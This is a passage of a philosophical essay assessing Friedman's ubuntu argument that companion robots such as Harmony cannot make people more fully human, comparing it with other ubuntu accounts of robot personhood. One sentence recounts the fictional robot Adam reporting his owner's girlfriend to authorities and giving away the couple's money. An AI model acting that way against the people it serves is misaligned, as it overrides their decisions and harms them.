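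The choice helps her argument because a man can be gentle with a robot on his own, while equality depends on both of them. Friedman could answer that gentleness, too, counts only where people depend on each other, so she would probably reach the same conclusion from Prozesky's list, though she would need to argue for that extra step.

### Chuck and Harmony

Friedman argues that people become fully human through humane relations with other human beings. She argues that they can't have such relations with humanoid robots, so they can't become fully human through robots. Her example is again Chuck, the Texan with the sex robot Harmony. The two take a road trip and sit talking by a campfire.

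However this feels to Chuck, he and Harmony aren't equals. Harmony isn't human and lacks human capacities, and people made it for their own use. John Danaher thinks humans and robots could be equals one day if they had similar powers, but he concedes that for now people are the masters. Nyholm thinks friendship requires equal moral standing, which is hard to ascribe to something its owner can sell.

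The relationship also lacks reciprocity, because Chuck may come to care for Harmony while Harmony only simulates caring for him. He may even feel solidarity with the robot, but according to Thaddeus Metz, solidarity means investing affection and emotion in others, and Harmony has neither.

Chuck can't become more fully human through Harmony, but he can't do so by watching television either, so this alone is no criticism of him. Friedman reaches a moral concern by adding two claims. Joanna Bryson argues that people have only a finite amount of time and attention for forming social relationships. According to Augustine Shutte, ubuntu makes becoming more fully human a person's deepest moral obligation, which people fulfil by entering ever more deeply into community with others. If Chuck spends all the time he has for people on Harmony, he loses chances to grow morally and neglects this duty.

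That is what concerns Friedman about crowding out. She means individual cases in which someone spends so much time with a robot that he sees much less of other people. She considers a world in which robots have replaced all human company a remote possibility. Many earlier writers had worried about loneliness, stress or mental decline, but Friedman's concern would remain even if Chuck were healthy and perfectly content.

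Whether Friedman's argument applies to him depends on what he would be doing without Harmony. She writes that he has replaced a potential human partner, but having a potential partner isn't the same as having a relationship. If he would have spent those evenings alone, the robot hasn't displaced any human company. Ubuntu also values relationships with people other than a romantic partner. A man who lives with a robot and spends his weekends helping his neighbours may have more humane relations than a husband who sees nobody but his wife. Friedman's argument explains why it would be a loss if robots crowded out human relationships, but it can't establish how often this happens.

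### Relationships that give nothing back

Some human relationships aren't reciprocal either. A newborn can't return its father's concern, and a woman with advanced dementia may no longer recognise the daughter who feeds her. Yet caring for them seems clearly good by the standards of ubuntu.

Friedman considers people who lack typical human capacities when she asks what makes someone human, but not when she discusses reciprocity. She suggests that humans share organic features that at least enable them to develop those capacities. This covers the baby, but it fits the woman with dementia less well because she is permanently losing them. Friedman could rightly say that mother and daughter still have equal moral standing and belong to the same community, but then her argument would rest on shared humanity, and reciprocity would not be necessary.

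If the criterion is shared humanity, no robot or dog can ever meet it, whatever it can do or feel. A widow who prefers her dog's company to her neighbours' would be neglecting the same duty as Chuck, although the dog is fond of her. Friedman might accept that, in which case her argument would be about anything that keeps people apart, and humanoid robots would matter only because they are unusually effective at it.

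She also discusses robots that bring people together and so seem to help them become more fully human. Kaspar is designed to make autistic children more open to interacting with other people. Other social robots have prompted conversations among residents of a community for older adults, and Neil McArthur suggests that sex robots might help victims of sexual trauma form intimate relationships again.

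Friedman replies that the robot is only a means. A child may practise with Kaspar, but he becomes more fully human through the people he talks to afterwards. Kaspar can help him only if it doesn't replace those people, and its developers worry that some children might find the robot more comfortable and talk to people less.

This reply preserves her conclusion but narrows it. People can't become fully human through robots alone, yet a robot might still do more for a child's moral growth than another hour by himself. To judge Kaspar, one would have to find out whether the children talk to other people more or less after a few months with it. This is consistent with Friedman's own advice, since she rejects an all-or-nothing verdict on humanoid robots and asks for careful thought about their design and where society uses them.

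### Have the robots outgrown the argument?

Friedman takes ubuntu as her starting point and neither defends nor criticises it, so she gives readers who reject the ideal no reason to accept her conclusion. She also limits her claims to the robots that existed when she wrote.

The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). According to the industry site HumanoidMegaHub, another firm, Counterpoint, put the total for the first nine months of the year above 38,000, with most of the recent growth in theme parks, shops and public venues.

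In 2022 Friedman reserved "humanoid" for robots as realistically human as their makers can manage, such as Harmony or Sophia. She put Pepper, a shiny white robot with a face and arms, in a separate class between these and robot vacuum cleaners, although *Social Robots and Society*, a chapter she co-wrote a year later, counts Pepper as humanoid. The industry uses the word even more loosely. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) defines a humanoid by its body, usually a torso, two arms and a head, and often two legs. The guide says most humanoids in use are research or showpiece machines, or early factory and warehouse robots, so most are probably not what Friedman had in mind.

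Few humanoid robots live with people. Wu (2026), in a Chinese newspaper report, cites IDC figures showing that household service made up a tiny share of 2025 shipments, while entertainment and commercial shows made up 36.8%. Wu also cites Stanford's AI Index, which put robots' success rate at 89.4% in simulation and about 12% in real homes. The chairman of Ecovacs, a maker of household robots, expects humanoids to enter homes in three to five years. Companionship is already part of the sales pitch, though. At a showroom in September 2026, a manager at the furniture company Shangpin told reporters that the company wanted robots to become warm companions in family life.

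Robot sales and better robot hands affect how likely crowding out is, but not whether Harmony cares about Chuck. Progress in AI is more relevant to that part of the argument. To show that robots lack human capacities, Friedman cites writers who deny that robots can reason or act morally. She admits in a footnote that both points are contested. Tshilidzi Marwala, for example, argues that machines can be more rational than people. Friedman explains that she relies on the sceptics because this allows her to formulate her argument.

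That is candid, but it gives little support to her denial that robots are rational, which has become harder to defend since 2022. She can drop the denial, because reciprocity and solidarity, as she describes them, require feeling, and a robot could be rational without feeling anything for Chuck. Her claim that people can't have humane relations with robots would be in doubt only if a robot really cared about its owner.

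Even then, a robot would not be its owner's equal as long as the owner could sell it. In a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Wright (2022) considered equality its most striking point and concluded that people would have to treat robots as equals before replacing human relationships with them. For Friedman, equal treatment would not be enough, because Harmony would still have no affection for Chuck even if the law gave robots every right a citizen has.

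### Could ubuntu make room for robots?

Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022), in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, also start from ubuntu and argue that a robot could be a person. Their example is Klara, the "artificial friend" of a sick girl called Josie in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara is loyal and kind, the family takes the robot in, and Josie comes to love it. They argue that this makes Klara a person by ubuntu standards.

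Jecker, Atuire and Ajei contrast Klara with Adam, a robot in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, who is sentient and brilliant at moral reasoning. Adam reports his owner's girlfriend to the authorities for an old lie under oath and gives away the money the couple depend on. On many Western theories his mind would make him a person, but they think he isn't one because he never becomes part of a human community.

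In their view, a person doesn't have to be sentient. They point out that in African relational thought people have duties to their ancestors, who no longer feel anything. They also cite work on robot carers according to which good care depends on how a carer behaves rather than on its inner states.

Friedman asks what happens to the human being, while Jecker, Atuire and Ajei ask about the standing of the robot, but the answer to the second question affects the answer to the first. If Klara is a person, Josie's friendship with Klara is a relationship with a person, and it would be strange to say that Josie can't grow morally through it. The two accounts agree in practice for now, because Jecker, Atuire and Ajei accept that today's robots are not like Klara. They would disagree about a robot that behaved exactly like Klara but felt nothing. Friedman would say that it offers only an imitation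 of friendship, whereas on the other view it might have earned a place in the family.

Friedman's position is the more cautious of the two. A family that buys a companion robot can't be sure it is loyal, as a novelist can guarantee that Klara is. They have only its behaviour to go by, which a company has designed to please them. In answering Sherry Turkle's worry that sociable robots let people avoid intimacy, Jecker, Atuire and Ajei grant that robots can harm human relationships. They partly blame companies that build robots for profit, and think better design could prevent this harm. John-Stewart Gordon criticised their account in *The African Relational Account of Social Robots* (2022), and their reply, *Two Steps Forward*, discusses, among other things, what "pro-social" means. The definition matters because good engineering could produce a person if acting kindly is enough, but would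 also have to produce feeling if a person has to mean well.

In *The Ubuntu Robot*, Coeckelbergh (2022) focuses more on how people use a robot than on what it is. He borrows Wittgenstein's view that words get their meaning from the activities in which people use them, and applies it to machines. Western companies build companion robots for lonely individuals, to serve each person's wishes. He expects few people to want such robots in a community where they still find company among their neighbours. An "ubuntu robot" might be the same machine as the Western one, but it would have a role within the group, which would also set its goals.

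On this view, Chuck's trouble began before he met Harmony, in a society that responds to loneliness by selling each lonely person a companion. Coeckelbergh suggests that the West needs ubuntu robots more than Africa does. He doesn't describe one in detail, but the robots that got older residents talking to each other come close, and Friedman has no objection to those. She and Coeckelbergh disagree less about robots than about which question to ask first. Friedman starts with what one man owes to his own moral growth, and Coeckelbergh with what kind of society would want such a robot. Hers is a rather individual question to put to a communal philosophy.

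### "Artefacts of Change"

Friedman returned to crowding out in March 2025, in *Artefacts of Change*, as part of a wider account of how humanoid robots may change people's lives. Much of robot ethics deals with conceptual disruption, such as whether a robot is a person or a tool. Friedman considers that debate worthwhile, but it mainly helps people decide how to treat robots, and she wants to know what robots do to the people around them.

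Friedman draws on post-phenomenology, a branch of philosophy that studies how technologies shape people's relation to the world, and cites work by her former supervisor Verbeek. Someone with a watch experiences a free afternoon differently from someone without one, and a person who wears glasses soon sees through them without noticing them. In her master's dissertation, Friedman attributed everything good or bad about technology to how people use it. She now gives the technology itself a larger role, because glasses and watches change their users' experience whether or not the users intend it.

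Friedman takes her question from post-phenomenology, but it provides no evidence, so she has to anticipate what robots will change. She says she does this early because a technology's bad effects are hard to undo once it is entrenched, and she judged the humanoid robots of 2025 to be still fairly rudimentary.

One change Friedman expects is in how people relate to technology. Most people regard a machine as a tool, but many feel differently about a robot with a face and want to treat it well. She thinks people could therefore come to regard a technology as an end in itself, and that if the law followed, it might come to regulate how people treat technologies more generally. The research she cites supports the claim that people feel this way about robots with faces. The spread to other technologies is conjecture, and her own view of humanoid robots counts against it. If people respond to the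 robot Sophia because it looks human, they have no reason to feel the same way about machines that don't look human.

Friedman also asks whether people with robot partners might come to think of a relationship as little more than getting what they want. David Levy has argued that customers could have an ideal companion by ordering a robot to suit their preferences. Dylan Evans doubts that it would satisfy them, because people want a partner who is free to leave and stays anyway. People with robot partners might also lose moral skills, which they learn by using them. Shannon Vallor calls this "moral deskilling". For example, someone who lives with an imperfect person has to learn patience, but would not need it with a robot that never sulks or forgets an appointment.

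This mechanism is plausible, and unlike the argument from ubuntu, it doesn't depend on accepting a particular ideal of character. Researchers could also test it by following new robot owners and measuring how they deal with other people's faults. Friedman offers no such data. She returns to the Japanese men with virtual girlfriends and adds Akihiko Kondo, who married a hologram in 2018. The journalist she quotes links the men's withdrawal to twenty years of economic stagnation. Neither example involves a robot, and if virtual characters can replace human partners, the concern extends well beyond humanoid robots, although Friedman could still say that a humanlike body makes the problem worse.

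The body matters more to her argument about self-understanding. Philosophers have long looked for what sets human beings apart, and each proposed trait becomes less secure when a machine appears to share it. For example, Aristotle called man a political animal, and the robot Sophia has appeared at a UN meeting. Few people would conclude that Sophia is human, but Friedman expects them to look for another distinguishing trait, and to look again as robots improve. Her example shows how such a search might start, but a publicity appearance falls far short of taking part in politics, so Sophia does not refute Aristotle's answer.

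She also thinks that people may come to see themselves as machines. Roboticists such as Hiroshi Ishiguro say that they build humanoid robots partly to learn what it means to be human, and Henrik Skaug Sætra has warned of "robotomorphy", in which people apply to themselves what they know about robots. Something similar happened when scientists studied rats and applied their findings to humans. But those scientists knew that they were looking at rats, whereas Chuck, sitting by the campfire with Harmony, is treating a machine as a person. Friedman holds that people respond to a robot as human while remaining acutely aware that it isn't, and she leaves open whether the response or the awareness will do more to change how they see themselves.
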